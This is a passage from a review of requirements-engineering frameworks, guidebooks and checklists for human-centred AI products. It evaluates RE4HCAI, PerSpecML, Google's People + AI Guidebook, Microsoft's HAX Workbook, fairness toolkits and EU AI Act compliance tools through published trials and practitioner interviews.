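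| Explainability and trust | What should users know about the system's limits? Should it display its confidence? | It underlines doubtful words but shows no percentages |
| Errors and failure | Where could errors come from, and how can users fix them? | Background noise; users can replay the passage and retype it |

The first question in the catalogue is whether AI can add any value. The catalogue advises teams that lack the expertise to manage AI to use something else. A later question is whether to automate a task or only assist the person doing it. The catalogue recommends automation for work that is boring, dangerous or impossible for people, and assistance where people enjoy the task, want control or face high stakes.

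Ahmad and colleagues introduce their framework with a long list of human differences that AI projects overlook, including age, gender, language, culture and emotions. The user-needs part of the catalogue has only one question about these differences, "How do you provide inclusion", and no list of people a product might exclude. The questions about bias in the data may reveal some omissions, but a team that has never thought about deaf users could answer every question without considering them.

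### From an answer to a requirement

Someone first goes through the catalogue with the people who know the project, writes an answer beside each question, and then turns the answers into diagrams. An overview diagram shows the system's main goal in an oval, connected to one box for each area. Each area also has its own diagram, with dashed squares for needs, hexagons for tasks, octagons for trade-offs and yellow rectangles for limitations. A blue tick marks the parts that come from the framework, so anything without a tick is specific to the project. Finally, the team reviews and corrects the diagrams.

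Some answers are not testable requirements. In a trial on video software, the answer on how well the system should work was that it should improve a video's resolution by four times, which is easy to check. The answer on whether the data was complete was only that the team had ensured this "in a technical way". For the transcription service, "an unmarked error may lead to a misquotation" is a good reason for a requirement, but a tester needs something like "the service highlights at least 80% of wrong words". The framework has no separate step for turning a reason into a testable requirement, so whether this happens depends on whoever fills in the table.

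One row of the catalogue swaps the usual meanings of "reactive" and "proactive". A reactive system normally waits for a request, while a proactive one acts without being asked. The catalogue defines them the other way round, so it lists the video software, which improves the picture without the viewer asking, as "reactive". In a later trial, largely the same researchers used "reactive" in its normal sense, for software that waits until somebody asks for a report. A team can avoid the confusion by writing down the behaviour, such as "the app sends reminders without being asked".

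The catalogue also describes precision as removing all false positives and recall as including all true positives, but each description is correct only when the measure is 100%.

### One expert and a video enhancer

The video software uses a trained model to sharpen 360-degree videos for virtual-reality headsets. When Ahmad and colleagues began their trial, the project had already finished its feature plan and built most of the features. They spent about eleven and a half hours over four sessions with the machine-learning expert who had built the model. Each of the first three sessions covered one area of the catalogue. In the fourth, the expert reviewed the diagrams and identified the requirements that the project could have settled at the start.

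The expert had not known the framework beforehand but later became the paper's fourth author. The expert may well have deserved the credit for giving the study so much time, but the only practitioner to judge the framework in this trial was therefore also one of the people presenting it.

The expert did not have time for all six areas, so the sessions covered only user needs, model needs and data needs. Ahmad and colleagues point out that these were the most popular areas in their survey. Respondents were less inclined to include feedback, explanation and errors in requirements work. The trial therefore did not test the catalogue where it should help most, on the questions that teams are least likely to raise themselves.

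The sessions did reveal that the original project took no account of how good the sharpened videos looked to viewers. After going through the catalogue, the expert planned to have viewers rate the videos and to change the model's training if the ratings were poor. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as future work, so the trial shows only a change of plan. The sessions also revealed possible biases concerning videos rather than people, such as the model doing worse on scenes with a lot of movement or sudden changes in light.

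The answer to the question about inclusion was "N/A", which is hard to accept for a virtual-reality product. Ahmad and colleagues mention that delayed frames can make viewers sick, and some people are presumably more prone to this. Viewers with poor eyesight might gain little from a sharper picture. No viewer took part in the sessions, and nothing in the catalogue or the procedure prevented the expert from moving on to the next question.

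Ahmad and colleagues put an asterisk beside each requirement that the project could have specified before testing its data on the model, and these asterisks may be their most useful result. About nine of the 13 entries for user needs have one, compared with four of 12 for model needs and ten of 25 for data needs. The expert could have said at the start who the viewers were, why they needed the product and how much sharper the picture should be. But it took several rounds of training to learn how much computing power the model needed, that it could handle clips of at most 20 frames, and that the original collection of 360-degree videos was too small and too uniform.

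This supports the theoretical argument that a team can state many user needs without a model, but the evidence is one expert's retrospective judgement of one project.

### A manager and a data scientist with different aims

The researchers found a clearer problem in a phone app that reminds people with type 2 diabetes to get up and move. Sensors record the person's movements, a model predicts whether they are sitting, and the app sends a message after a long period of sitting. *Requirements Elicitation and Modelling of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2023) reports separate sessions with the project manager, the data scientist and a software engineer, which again covered only the first three areas. The researchers later interviewed the manager and the engineer about the framework, but the data scientist was unavailable.

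One of the catalogue's questions is how each kind of mistake affects the user. Here, a false positive is a reminder to stand up sent to somebody already standing or walking, and a false negative is a missed reminder. The manager thought that false reminders would irritate people and put them off the app, while they would hardly notice a missed one, so the team should aim for high precision. The data scientist, however, had evaluated the model by its accuracy alone. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the team had not discussed the consequences of the two mistakes before starting the project.

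The difference matters because the app's data contained far more sitting than standing or walking. Suppose the team tests two models on 1,000 readings, 900 of them from people who are sitting. Suppose also that the app sends a reminder whenever the model predicts "sitting". Model A predicts "sitting" every time, while Model B uses each reading to predict whether the person is sitting, standing or walking.

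| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting, reminder sent (true positives) | 900 | 800 |
| Sitting, no reminder (false negatives) | 0 | 100 |
| Not sitting, reminder sent (false positives) | 100 | 10 |
| Not sitting, no reminder (true negatives) | 0 | 90 |
| **Accuracy** | 90% | 89% |
| **Precision** | 90% | 98.8% |

Model A has the higher accuracy, so a data scientist who looked only at accuracy would choose it. But it sends 100 false reminders, compared with Model B's ten. Model A would tell people to stand up every time they were already on their feet, which is what the manager wanted to avoid. Its precision is still a respectable 90%, because sitting is so common that a model which always predicts it is usually right.

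Accuracy picks the worse product because it treats both mistakes as equally bad. Suppose one false reminder does *c* times as much harm as one missed reminder. The total harm is then 100*c* for Model A and 10*c* + 100 for Model B, so Model B is better when

90*c* > 100, or *c* > 1.11

If a false reminder is twice as bad as a missed one, Model B is better, with a total of 120 against Model A's 200. If the two are equally bad, Model A is better, with 100 against 110. So the team needs at least a rough idea of *c* before it can choose a model.

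The manager's view of *c* was plausible, but no patient took part in the sessions. Ahmad and colleagues note that missed reminders could delay a patient's clinical goals, even if the patient never notices them. But a patient who turns the app off after a few false reminders will miss every later reminder. The team could have learned more by letting a few patients try the app for a week. Ahmad and colleagues give no error counts for the real model, so it's unclear whether choosing by accuracy made the app worse.

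The diagrams showed other gaps in what team members knew about each other's work. The data scientist had found that the model needed 128 sensor records at a time, instead of 27, to tell standing from walking, but the manager learned this only from the diagram. The manager liked the diagrams but struggled with some of the catalogue's technical terms. The diagram of data needs was hard to follow because it held so much information.

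Ahmad and colleagues' conclusion that most human-centred aspects were missing from the initial planning seems too strong. The project team had started from research on how people with type 2 diabetes behave, and dropped a plan to take account of mood because it would have meant sending users too many messages. The team had thought about its users, but had not connected that thinking to how it scored the model.

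### What a nearly finished project can't show

Ahmad and colleagues chose to study the video and reminder projects at a late stage to see what the teams had overlooked. This is a sensible way to find gaps, but it can't show whether using the catalogue from the start would have changed how the projects turned out.

By that point, the people answering the questions have learned a lot from the project. The reminder team could explain, for example, that sitting with crossed legs produces different sensor readings from sitting upright, because this had already caused trouble with the data. On the first day, they might have answered the question about diversity of data with "collect data from different users" and not considered posture.

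Questions are also easier to answer when nothing depends on the answer. An expert can easily agree that viewers should rate the videos in some future version. At the start of the project, the same answer would have meant finding viewers and perhaps delaying the release, and a manager might have refused. The reminder team could likewise have agreed on precision in the first week and gone back to accuracy when a deadline approached.

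Even if an early discussion would have helped, the catalogue may not have been the reason. In both trials, researchers spent hours asking people about their work. A project manager and a data scientist who talked for half an hour about annoying reminders might have discovered their disagreement without a catalogue or a diagram. To separate these effects, researchers would need to give some teams the catalogue and others an ordinary planning meeting of the same length, and compare what they built. Ahmad and colleagues list a comparison of projects with and without the framework as future work.

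### Using a catalogue from the start

Ahmad, Arora and colleagues, in *Requirements Elicitation in the Age of AI*, describe a later trial at an earlier stage of a project. The trial was a two-hour workshop with four people who were starting to build software for checking supermarket shelves. Someone photographs a shelf, and the software reports whether the products are where the marketing department wants them. An outside client had supplied the problem and the data.

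The four could not yet answer many of the questions. They did not know which kind of mistake was worse, but they could work out the consequences of each. If the software overlooks a missing product, the marketing department loses out. If it reports a correctly placed product as misplaced, the department accuses a shop that did nothing wrong. They could not decide between automation and assistance because they did not know whether the person taking the photograph would check the report. They also did not know whether the client's data was biased.

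A workshop like this produces questions for the client more than requirements. That may be the better use of a catalogue, since the team can still act on the answers. Ahmad and colleagues did not report what the client answered or whether the answers changed the software. Even with the catalogue, the team had to learn by trial and error. The client's photographs showed products only from the front, which caused problems in training because the model could not recognise products turned sideways.

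The researchers interviewed seven of the eight people from the three projects. Two from the supermarket project thought the catalogue would be useful as a checklist for new projects or for gathering a client's requirements. The data scientist on the video project spoke most directly about timing, and thought that "a few things would have been different" with the framework from the beginning. The data scientist is presumably the expert who co-authored the earlier paper, and the comment is a guess about a project that had already taken another course.

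Ouhbi, Levy and colleagues (2026) compare RE4HCAI with a set of humanist principles for technology in health care, but do not try the framework on a project. They find that its six areas cover many of these principles but do not explicitly address environmental sustainability, and that the framework has little on democratic participation.

### PerSpecML and its staged trials

Villamizar and colleagues tested PerSpecML in stages, revising it after each. It contains 59 concerns, which are things a team may need to specify, grouped under 28 tasks. (*Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (2025) gives the number as 60.) The team works through five perspectives in order: system objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data. For each concern, the team decides whether it applies, answers a question about it in a template, and rates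 it as desirable, important or essential.

The user-experience perspective has nine concerns:

- what value users get from the predictions
- how forcefully the system pushes them to follow a prediction
- how often it interacts with them
- how it displays its results
- how users provide data for further learning
- how well the model reaches its decisions, and how
- who is responsible for unexpected results
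- what a wrong prediction costs the user
- what training users need

Several of these concerns were relevant to the reminder app. A team that had discussed forcefulness, frequency and the harm a wrong prediction could do would very likely have discussed annoying reminders. PerSpecML also shows how one concern affects another. For example, if users need to know why the model made a decision, some kinds of model may be ruled out. The template marks certain concerns, such as which algorithm to use, with an "E" because the team can settle them only by experimenting.

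PerSpecML has much more than RE4HCAI on running and maintaining a system, and less on explanation, user control and recovery from errors. It also suggests who should handle each task, from business owners and domain experts to designers, engineers and data scientists. End users are not among these roles, so a designer or domain expert has to speak for them.

In the first trial, 53 professionals at a Brazilian logistics company and 15 university students used an early version on a made-up task, a system to help a bank manager decide on loans by classifying customers as good or bad payers. They then rated the relevance of each perspective as high or low. Of the 68 participants, 67 rated data high, 66 objectives, 65 the model, 63 infrastructure and 58 user experience. Villamizar and colleagues take this as a sign that user experience comes second to data and models in practice. The order matches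 what larger surveys found, but 58 out of 68 is 85%, and a two-point scale can't show how much less participants cared about user experience. The task may also have lowered its rating, because the only user named was the bank manager, not the loan applicant.

Next, the researchers wrote specifications for two finished systems at a large Brazilian oil company, and six people who had built the systems discussed the results. One system warns refineries when their smells are likely to bring complaints from neighbours, and the other monitors refinery flames for wasteful burning. A data scientist on the flame system said that PerSpecML would have prompted the team to consider forcefulness early, whereas they had considered it only during validation. This is a specific example of a question about users coming up late, but like the RE4HCAI trials, it relies on hindsight.

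The last trial is the strongest because the projects were new. Fourteen people at Americanas, a Brazilian e-commerce company, used PerSpecML to specify one system that sorts products into categories and another that recommends them to customers. Eleven had no more than two years' experience with machine learning. Participants liked being able to see which tasks involved other teams, and one said that their projects often dealt with such concerns only "when it is clearly too late". Three experienced data scientists who had led the teams then reviewed the specifications favourably.

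Villamizar and colleagues therefore have evidence that teams can use a catalogue at the start of a project and that they like it. The participants' approval does not show that the specifications were better than those the teams would otherwise have written, or that customers got better recommendations. The company's data science team adopted PerSpecML for some kinds of project, which is more persuasive than a good questionnaire rating, but it postponed full adoption pending further evaluations.

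Both catalogues date from 2023 and assume that a team trains its own model. A team building on somebody else's language model can skip the questions about splitting data and choosing an algorithm, and may be unable to answer those about where the training data came from. False positives and false negatives also fit poorly when the output is a paragraph of text. The video project had a similar difficulty because its model predicts pixel values, so the expert had to replace the choice between precision and recall with a different measure. The questions about users, control, explanation and recovery from errors need less adaptation, but nobody tried most of these parts of RE4HCAI in the three projects.

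### Working down from principles

In *An HCAI Methodological Framework (HCAI-MF)*, Xu, Gao and Dainoff (2023) propose a requirement hierarchy rather than a list of questions. It runs from broad goals through eight principles and more specific guidelines to measurable requirements. Each upper item leads to several lower ones that serve it. The hierarchy does not depend on how a team obtains its model, so it also applies to products built on language models.

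For the reminder app, the goal might be to help people with diabetes move more, and one of the principles is that people should keep control. A guideline could be "make reminders easy to stop", and a detailed requirement could be "the user can silence reminders for an hour with one tap". If a developer later wants to remove this feature, the team can trace it back to the reason it was included. The hierarchy helps teams turn a broad intention into a testable requirement, a step that RE4HCAI leaves to whoever fills in the table. It helps less with finding out what users want. Xu and colleagues expect teams to use interviews and similar methods for that, and a team that worked only from the principles might never learn that false reminders annoy people.

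Xu and colleagues' case study concerns cars that share the driving with a person. They derived high-level requirements from a literature review and consultations with industry experts. For example, drivers should be able to accept, reject or override the car's suggestions, and the car should monitor the driver and take over if the driver stops responding. These aims are reasonable, but nobody could test them without knowing how long a driver must be unresponsive or how quickly the car has to act. Xu and colleagues were still consulting more stakeholders to check the findings and work out more detailed requirements, so the case study is not detailed enough to show whether the hierarchy works.

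The two requirements can also conflict. A driver who is awake but slow to react may want to stay in control when the car takes over. Human control and safety are both among the eight principles, and the hierarchy does not rank them, so the team would still have to decide how many seconds the car should wait.

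## Guidebooks and checklists, and the practitioners who use them

Five of RE4HCAI's six areas come from the *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), which Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team wrote for designers and product managers. Teams pick what they can use from its advice, examples and exercises. Researchers ran most of the catalogue trials themselves, but practitioners have used the guidebook without a researcher present, so interviews with them give a better idea of what happens to such advice in an ordinary company.

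The guidebook's six chapters cover user needs, data, people's understanding of the system, explanation, feedback and errors, and each has a worksheet. Google PAIR's updated edition of May 2021 also contains design patterns, case studies and a workshop kit. Google has revised the guidebook again since then, and *People-centered AI*, a session on generative AI at its 2024 developer conference, offered advice from the "recently updated" version. Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025) lists five newer principles: matching the system's autonomy to the user and the task, fitting data and tests to how people really behave, continuing to revise safety measures, adapting the system to feedback, and supporting activities that people enjoy. The older editions are the ones researchers have studied, and their first worksheet deals most directly with early planning.

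### The first worksheet

Google PAIR's *User Needs + Defining Success* is a ten-page worksheet for a meeting of people from as many parts of the project as possible. It has four exercises. The first two take several sessions each, and the last two take about an hour each.

The team begins by listing the user research it already has, with a date, source and summary for each item. A team with no research to list learns that it is guessing about its users. It then writes down one user need and compares it with two lists of situations, one where AI is probably better than a simpler solution and one where it probably isn't. For the transcription service, situations from both lists apply. Handling natural speech requires AI, but mistakes may be so serious for a court reporter that AI is a poor choice. The worksheet has no scoring system, so the team has to decide whether AI can help with this need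 and write down why.

Google PAIR's *User Needs*, the chapter behind the worksheet, recommends starting with the question "How might we solve...?" rather than "Can we use AI to...?" Often a simple rule works just as well as AI and is easier to build, explain and maintain. PAIR's *Determine if AI adds value* gives the example of an exercise app that suggests workouts based on the user's taste in music, when people would probably have a better experience choosing their own.

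In the second exercise, the team finds out which tasks people want to hand over and which they would rather do themselves with some help. The suggested interview questions don't mention AI. The interviewer asks what the person would teach a new coworker first, how often they repeat an action, and which duties they would give a human assistant. A court reporter might gladly let an assistant check the spelling of names but not decide who was speaking. The answer can also depend on the day, so a team that asks only once could easily get it wrong. In one of Google PAIR's examples, a cook in a hurry uses the automatic setting on a rice cooker during the week but makes sushi rice by hand at the weekend.

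The third exercise covers the "reward function", the guidebook's name for the formula that determines which predictions count as right. The team lists examples of true and false positives and negatives, decides whether to favour precision or recall, and writes down what users will gain and lose. The manager and the data scientist of the diabetes reminder app had different views on whether to favour precision or recall and had never discussed them, so an hour with the worksheet would very likely have helped. A wrong choice is also fairly easy to correct, because a team can often make a finished model more or less cautious by changing one threshold.

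Correcting a wrong prediction target takes more work. For this, the chapter suggests asking what would happen to users, their families and society if the model met its objective perfectly. The developers of the American health-risk model would have needed to know about the unequal spending on Black and white patients to answer this fully, but trying to would at least have made them look beyond the model's accuracy.

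In the last exercise, the team completes a sentence about what it will do if a particular measure crosses a threshold. For a running app, it might promise to check the model if users reject more than 20% of the suggested routes and playlists. The team then considers whether the measure is meaningful for all users, whether it could harm some of them, and whether it will still make sense on day 1,000. Finally, the team schedules a review.

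This exercise could have helped the team that van der Maden and colleagues heard about, where nobody wanted to say what they would do if the product scored only 0.5 for groundedness. Agreeing on a threshold is easier before anyone has a disappointing score to defend, but a team can still choose a convenient response. In one of Google PAIR's examples, if over 60% of users download the app and never use it, the team should revisit its marketing strategy, even though those users may not have needed the app.

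### Microsoft's planning spreadsheet

Microsoft's *HAX Workbook* helps a team plan how to follow the company's 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction, such as making clear why the system did what it did. Microsoft recommends using this spreadsheet early, while the team is defining requirements, and having people from design, AI, engineering and project management in the discussion. The work has five steps:

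1. Select the guidelines that are relevant to the planned product.
2. Estimate what they would require of the interface, the model, the data and the engineering.
3. Outline these requirements for each guideline, starting with those that would have the most impact, and rate the work by T-shirt size (small, medium, large and so on).
4. Decide which guidelines to follow, weighing the effect on users against the cost.
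5. Track progress.

The second and third steps deal with the division of labour that Subramonyam and colleagues described, in which a designer specifies the screens and an engineer builds the rest. Suppose the transcription team wants to show users which words are doubtful. The designer has to decide how to mark them, the model has to produce a confidence score for each word, and someone has to check that low scores correspond to mistakes. A designer who joins after the team has chosen a model without such scores can't add them by redrawing the screen. People on product teams made a similar point to Microsoft, and one said that a specification without the guidelines built in is "gonna be too rigid to respond".

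Microsoft created the workbook after observing that teams were most successful when they brought all disciplines together and planned for the guidelines early. That is plausible, but Microsoft was observing its own teams, and those that worked this way may have succeeded for other reasons, such as being well run.

The workbook is for use early in a project, but only after somebody has chosen a product, so a team could complete all five steps for a product that nobody needs. The fourth step could also work against smaller groups of users. Recording more second-language speakers, for example, might be a "large" job that benefits a minority, and a team that always picked the best ratio of impact to effort would keep postponing it in favour of "small" jobs that benefit everyone, such as adding an undo button. The spreadsheet would at least show that the team had considered the recordings.

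### How 31 practitioners used Google's guidebook

*Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on how people use such advice. It draws on interviews with 31 designers, user researchers and product managers from 23 teams at 14 organisations, whose products ranged from code completion to medical diagnosis. Each participant described a recent time they had used the People + AI Guidebook, and some shared worksheets or slides they had made.

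Participants told Yildirim and colleagues how the guidebook had influenced product design, which was the main use the researchers expected, but many had also used it to teach. One gave a talk based on it to between 60 and 80 designers and product managers, and a few used its chapters as the outline of an internal course. People new to AI taught themselves from it. Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own guidelines, using Google's as a benchmark, because they wanted examples from their own field. One participant who worked on medical images wanted examples specific to medical images, not just to medicine.

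Others valued it for its vocabulary. One participant said that colleagues sometimes used the same term for different things, or different terms for the same thing. The word "performance" caused this problem between data scientists and software engineers. In a team working on medical diagnosis, a designer asked colleagues to fill in a worksheet separately, stating who the product was for, what it was for and how it would benefit the user. Their answers differed, and the team discussed them until it agreed. Writing separately was probably important, because in an open discussion people might have agreed with the first answer without noticing that they had assumed something else.

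The guidebook also helped people win arguments. A product manager explained that without principles, a discussion of how a feature should work can come down to personal preference. When a user researcher presented findings from interviews, the data scientists asked how far the findings could be generalised, and the researcher was glad to have the guidebook to cite. Being able to cite it gives some weight to people who, like many of those Rakova and colleagues interviewed, see a problem but lack the standing to make others listen. But citing Google's guidebook doesn't make a small interview study more representative, and a designer could just as easily use its reputation to support a poor recommendation.

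### The search team and the wrong measure

A product manager who worked on search described a project where nobody had framed the problem first. The data science team had to predict when all the relevant results had loaded, so that the search could stop, and worked to improve a measure called "time to last result". User research then showed that people cared only about the first three results and didn't mind if the rest were still loading, so the model could have met its target without anyone noticing an improvement.

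The user research, not the guidebook, revealed this. The product manager now uses the guidebook to check that a model addresses a real problem, and says that before this, much of what colleagues released "didn't work". Participants from several other teams also recalled projects that failed or were cancelled, and thought they should have spent more time defining the problem. One had tested a feature and found that nobody really wanted it. Another participant's projects usually arrived "pre-baked with machine learning", so the participant rarely had a chance to ask whether the product should use it.

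Most participants learned of serious problems only during testing or after release. One team learned mostly through internal tests of a live feature, when changes were already expensive. The participants knew and liked the guidebook, so knowing the right questions was evidently not enough to make them raise those questions early. Some may have turned to the guidebook only because something had already gone wrong, in which case it could not have helped them earlier.

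Participants used the chapter on data collection and evaluation the least. Most said they didn't need it because they worked with models that somebody else had already trained. Of the 20 who were not in lead roles, only three had helped to collect the first training data. This matters for fairness because the few who did help to choose data seemed more aware of possible bias. A designer who receives a finished model can still compare how well it works for different groups, but the guidebook puts much of its advice on bias in the data chapter, which such a designer is likely to skip.

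### Help that came too late for choosing the problem

The main complaint was that the guidebook helped people improve a product but not find the right one to build. One participant said that it "really focuses on optimizing a design you already have". The guidebook's first chapter is on user needs, but its first exercise starts with a need that the team has already identified. A product manager explained that before then, somebody has to know what kinds of problem machine learning can solve. Product managers often don't know enough to ask a data scientist about this.

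One user researcher found that people couldn't usefully say where they wanted machine intelligence, and concluded that it was better to learn which parts of their work were painful. The second exercise recommends something close to this. Several teams looked for matches between users' problems and the models or data the teams already had, and a few wrote their own lists of what AI can do.

A count of the guidelines supports the complaint. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, found 113 guidelines from Google, 59 from Apple and 18 from Microsoft, and sorted them by subject. Only five were about whether AI would add value to a product, and seven, many of them vague, were about fairness, while 26 were about errors and 24 about users' expectations. These counts are a rough measure, since one good question about value could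 matter more than 20 tips on error messages. Still, the companies had written much more about how an AI product should behave than about whether to build it.

Yildirim and colleagues' sample is biased in favour of the guidebook. All 31 participants had already used it, and 16 of them worked at Google. The researchers acknowledge that they may have recruited people who are unusually motivated to use such resources. People who gave up after one chapter would have had little reason to take part. The researchers also worked at Google at the time, and two had worked on similar guidelines, though neither of the two conducted interviews. The researchers saw no difference between participants inside and outside Google, which is mildly reassuring. They could not recruit any engineers or data scientists, so the reports that engineers and data scientists found the guidebook useful come from the colleagues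 who had persuaded them to try it.

Participants often believed that the guidebook had improved their products, but several had trouble measuring the effect. The interviews are therefore weak evidence that the guidebook leads to better products, though they are good evidence that people use it for teaching and persuasion. The criticism that the guidebook comes too late is more convincing than the praise, because it came from people who liked the guidebook, about half of whom worked for the company that published it.

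### A fairness checklist and two sets of cards

Madaio and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist together with product managers, data scientists, engineers, designers and consultants. *RAI Guidelines* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024) draws on this checklist for five of its guidelines. Under these five, a team should identify possible harms, encourage people to report harm, document the system, report results for different groups, and check that the data fits the intended uses.

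Madaio and colleagues also found that pressure to release products quickly discouraged practitioners from raising ethical concerns. A checklist can make this easier, because a junior data scientist who brings up an item on it is following a procedure rather than accusing the team of carelessness. But the same pressure can lead people to tick the item without discussing it. Which happens probably depends less on the item's wording than on whether a manager will accept a delay when the team can't honestly tick it.

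ECCOLA, by Vakkuri and colleagues, divides the questions into a set of cards for researchers and technologists. It draws on general ethics guidelines, such as those of the engineering association IEEE and the EU's advice on trustworthy AI. Constantinides and colleagues argue that cards like these are rarely tied to current regulation and that many such tools serve only one type of specialist. They propose 22 guidelines instead, each with an example and a list of the roles that should consider it. They took 16 from research papers and added six after experts on standards reviewed the list. The additions are mostly procedures, such as obtaining an ethics committee's approval and retiring a system safely.

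The division into roles is the most distinctive part. Here are some of the guidelines in shortened form.

| Guideline | Designers | Engineers and researchers | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the intended uses with the relevant parties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identify possible harms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan how to reduce those harms | Yes | No | Yes |
| Report results by age, gender and ethnicity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
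| Check that the datasets fit the intended uses | No | Yes | No |
| Look for measurement errors in the input data | No | Yes | No |

Some of these assignments are hard to defend. The example for reducing harms includes changing how the team samples its data and protecting the model against attacks during training. Engineers do this work, yet they are the only group left out. Designers and managers don't see the guideline on whether the data fits the intended uses, although they may know those uses best. A tool meant to bring roles together could repeat the separation that kept designers out of the session where experts labelled training data.

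The guidelines also start after early planning, since their first phase, development, already consists of designing and coding. A team has to identify the harms and intended uses of its system, but none of the 22 guidelines concerns whether anybody needs the system.

Constantinides and colleagues turned the guidelines into digital cards after ten practitioners told them, among other things, that the number of guidelines was difficult to handle. For each card, the user says whether the team has implemented the guideline and, if not, whether it should in future. A "yes" to either question leads to a box for details, while two "no" answers send the card to a pile labelled "inapplicable". However, a team that has not checked its results for different ethnic groups, and has no time to do so, could also answer "no" twice, and the summary would then wrongly suggest that the check didn't matter for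 its product.

In a study at one large technology company, 14 engineers, researchers, designers and managers found the guidelines usable in different roles and said they encouraged reflection early in development. Constantinides and colleagues also report that the guidelines were grounded in current regulation, but interviews with practitioners are a poor way to establish this. Their stronger evidence is a table that links each guideline to international standards and to articles of the EU's AI Act. They made the table before the Act became law, so it can go out of date, a problem they also identify in other cards.

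Neither ECCOLA nor the 22 guidelines are clearly better for early planning. The 22 guidelines should be more useful to a company that has to show a regulator what it did. ECCOLA is less tied to any one law, which may suit a team that mainly struggles to notice the ethical questions.

### The complaint that toolkits treat ethics as a technical job

In 2021, Richmond Wong, Michael Madaio and Nick Merrill searched for AI ethics toolkits as a practitioner might, found 57 candidates and analysed 27 of them. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023), they argue that the toolkits contradict themselves. Many describe fairness as a social problem that requires involving many kinds of people, but then offer technical methods for one technical person to apply. Few give guidance on how to involve people without a technical background, or on what to do when a more powerful colleague disagrees.

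This fits the interviews by Rakova and colleagues, whose participants lacked authority more than knowledge. A better measure of the gap in error rates between two groups would not have helped someone whose manager did not want to hear about it. Wong and colleagues recommend that toolkits support non-technical work, help teams engage with people from other backgrounds, and treat ethics as a matter for collective action. They chose the 27 toolkits for variety and signs of use, so the sample shows that the problem is common among well-known toolkits but does not give a reliable percentage. They also examined what the toolkits contain, and people do not always use them as written.

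This criticism applies only partly to Google's worksheets and Microsoft's workbook, because both require people with different jobs to meet. Neither includes a step for handling a disagreement about whether the product should exist, such as one between a designer who opposes it and a manager who has already set a release date.

Yildirim and colleagues' interviews provide the best reply. People used the guidebook to negotiate, to teach colleagues and to give designers a say in decisions, although Google had written it mainly as design advice. So a toolkit can support social work even if it contains little about it. This evidence is limited, since the interviewees were keen users, and the designer whose projects came "pre-baked" still couldn't question those projects. Wong and colleagues don't reject toolkits either. They are wary of suggesting that a kit can solve such problems, but they consider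 the format worth improving because so many people use it, and one of them, Madaio, helped to design the fairness checklist.

A checklist's authority can also come from the law, which could make questions about fairness or safety as binding as questions about privacy already are.

### What the EU's AI Act requires, and a toolkit that goes further

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. One of the first tasks under the Act is to classify the product. According to *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues, 2025), providers, the organisations that develop AI systems or put them on the market, must decide whether their system's risk is prohibited, high or limited. The answer depends on what the system can do and where they intend people to use it. A team therefore has to state the intended use before it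 can classify its product, and it has good reason to do both early, because work on a prohibited system would be wasted.

Providers of high-risk systems have further duties, and so do deployers, the organisations that use these systems. Constantinides and colleagues summarise three articles that bear on planning. Article 9 requires a risk management system that covers the system's entire life. Article 10 requires suitable management of training and testing data, including attention to bias. Article 17 requires written policies and procedures for managing quality. Article 10 is the hardest to satisfy late in a project, because a team that finds an important group missing from its data may have to collect more and retrain the model.

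These duties concern risk more than usefulness, so a provider could document every risk of a product without finding out whether anyone wanted it. The Act also omits things that responsible-AI guidelines often include. Hollanek and colleagues point out that it does not require consulting the people a system affects or assessing its environmental impact. The 22 guidelines include an environmental assessment and link it to an article of the draft Act, but such a link shows that the law touches on a subject, not that it requires anyone to act.

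Hollanek and colleagues' toolkit is a free web application for developers of high-risk AI, especially small and medium-sized companies. Academics in Britain built it with an Italian AI company over about a year and a half. In the company's experience, compliance experts write checklists in language other departments can't interpret, and the lists are so long and tedious that people bypass important decisions. Each task in the toolkit therefore comes with a reason for doing it, a link to the relevant part of the Act, and step-by-step instructions. Teams type in their answers and can download them as a record for an audit.

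The tasks fall into seven "spaces", including ones for business aims, risks, consulting the people affected, and data. In the first space, a team analyses the problem it wants to solve, looks at past incidents with AI and justifies using AI at all. Deciding against AI is an acceptable result, which Hollanek and colleagues call the "exit door". This comes closer to addressing the question that practitioners found missing from Google's guidebook, though it is more useful for rejecting bad ideas than for finding good ones.

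Hollanek and colleagues first planned a fixed sequence of phases, but changed it so that teams would return to earlier answers. For example, when a team works on its data, the toolkit sends it back to the space on risks to consider who is underrepresented. This would have given a team like CarCorp's, whose product changed when it ran short of data, a reason to look again at what would happen to people with low credit scores. The researchers also planned at first to give users no way to mark a task as complete. They later added colours, rather than tick marks, so that users could see their progress without treating a topic as finished. This is a sensible response to box-ticking, although a hurried team could presumably still rush through the topics.

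In August and September 2024, 74 people tried the toolkit: three executives of a small AI provider, 17 staff of a telecommunications company and 54 practitioners on a master's course. They judged how easy it was to navigate and understand, and how it might fit into their organisations. The sessions did not test whether using the toolkit would lead a team to plan a different product.

The toolkit separates the tasks that the law requires from optional material, which users can skip. Hollanek and colleagues try to encourage consultation with examples of how it can benefit a business. A company that wants only its compliance document can still complete the required tasks without talking to anyone its system will affect.

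## Choosing what to build: workshops with toolkits for early AI concepts

Practitioners who used Google's guidebook said it helped them improve a product but came too late to help them choose one. Researchers have designed toolkits for this earlier stage, when a team is still thinking up products. These toolkits help the team compare several rough ideas and drop most of them, whereas a requirements catalogue helps it describe one chosen product in detail.

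Suppose the transcription start-up has its ten thousand hours of broadcasts and a speech model, but no product. It could offer journalists transcripts accurate enough to quote, or a search tool that finds a passage in a long recording. A catalogue would help the team ask useful questions about either product. But if the team only considered transcripts, it might not notice that the search tool would be easier to build, because it would still work with far more wrong words.

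Comparing ideas also makes people more critical. *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people rated a design more highly and were more reluctant to criticise it when they saw it alone than when they saw several at once.

### Starting from what AI does tolerably well

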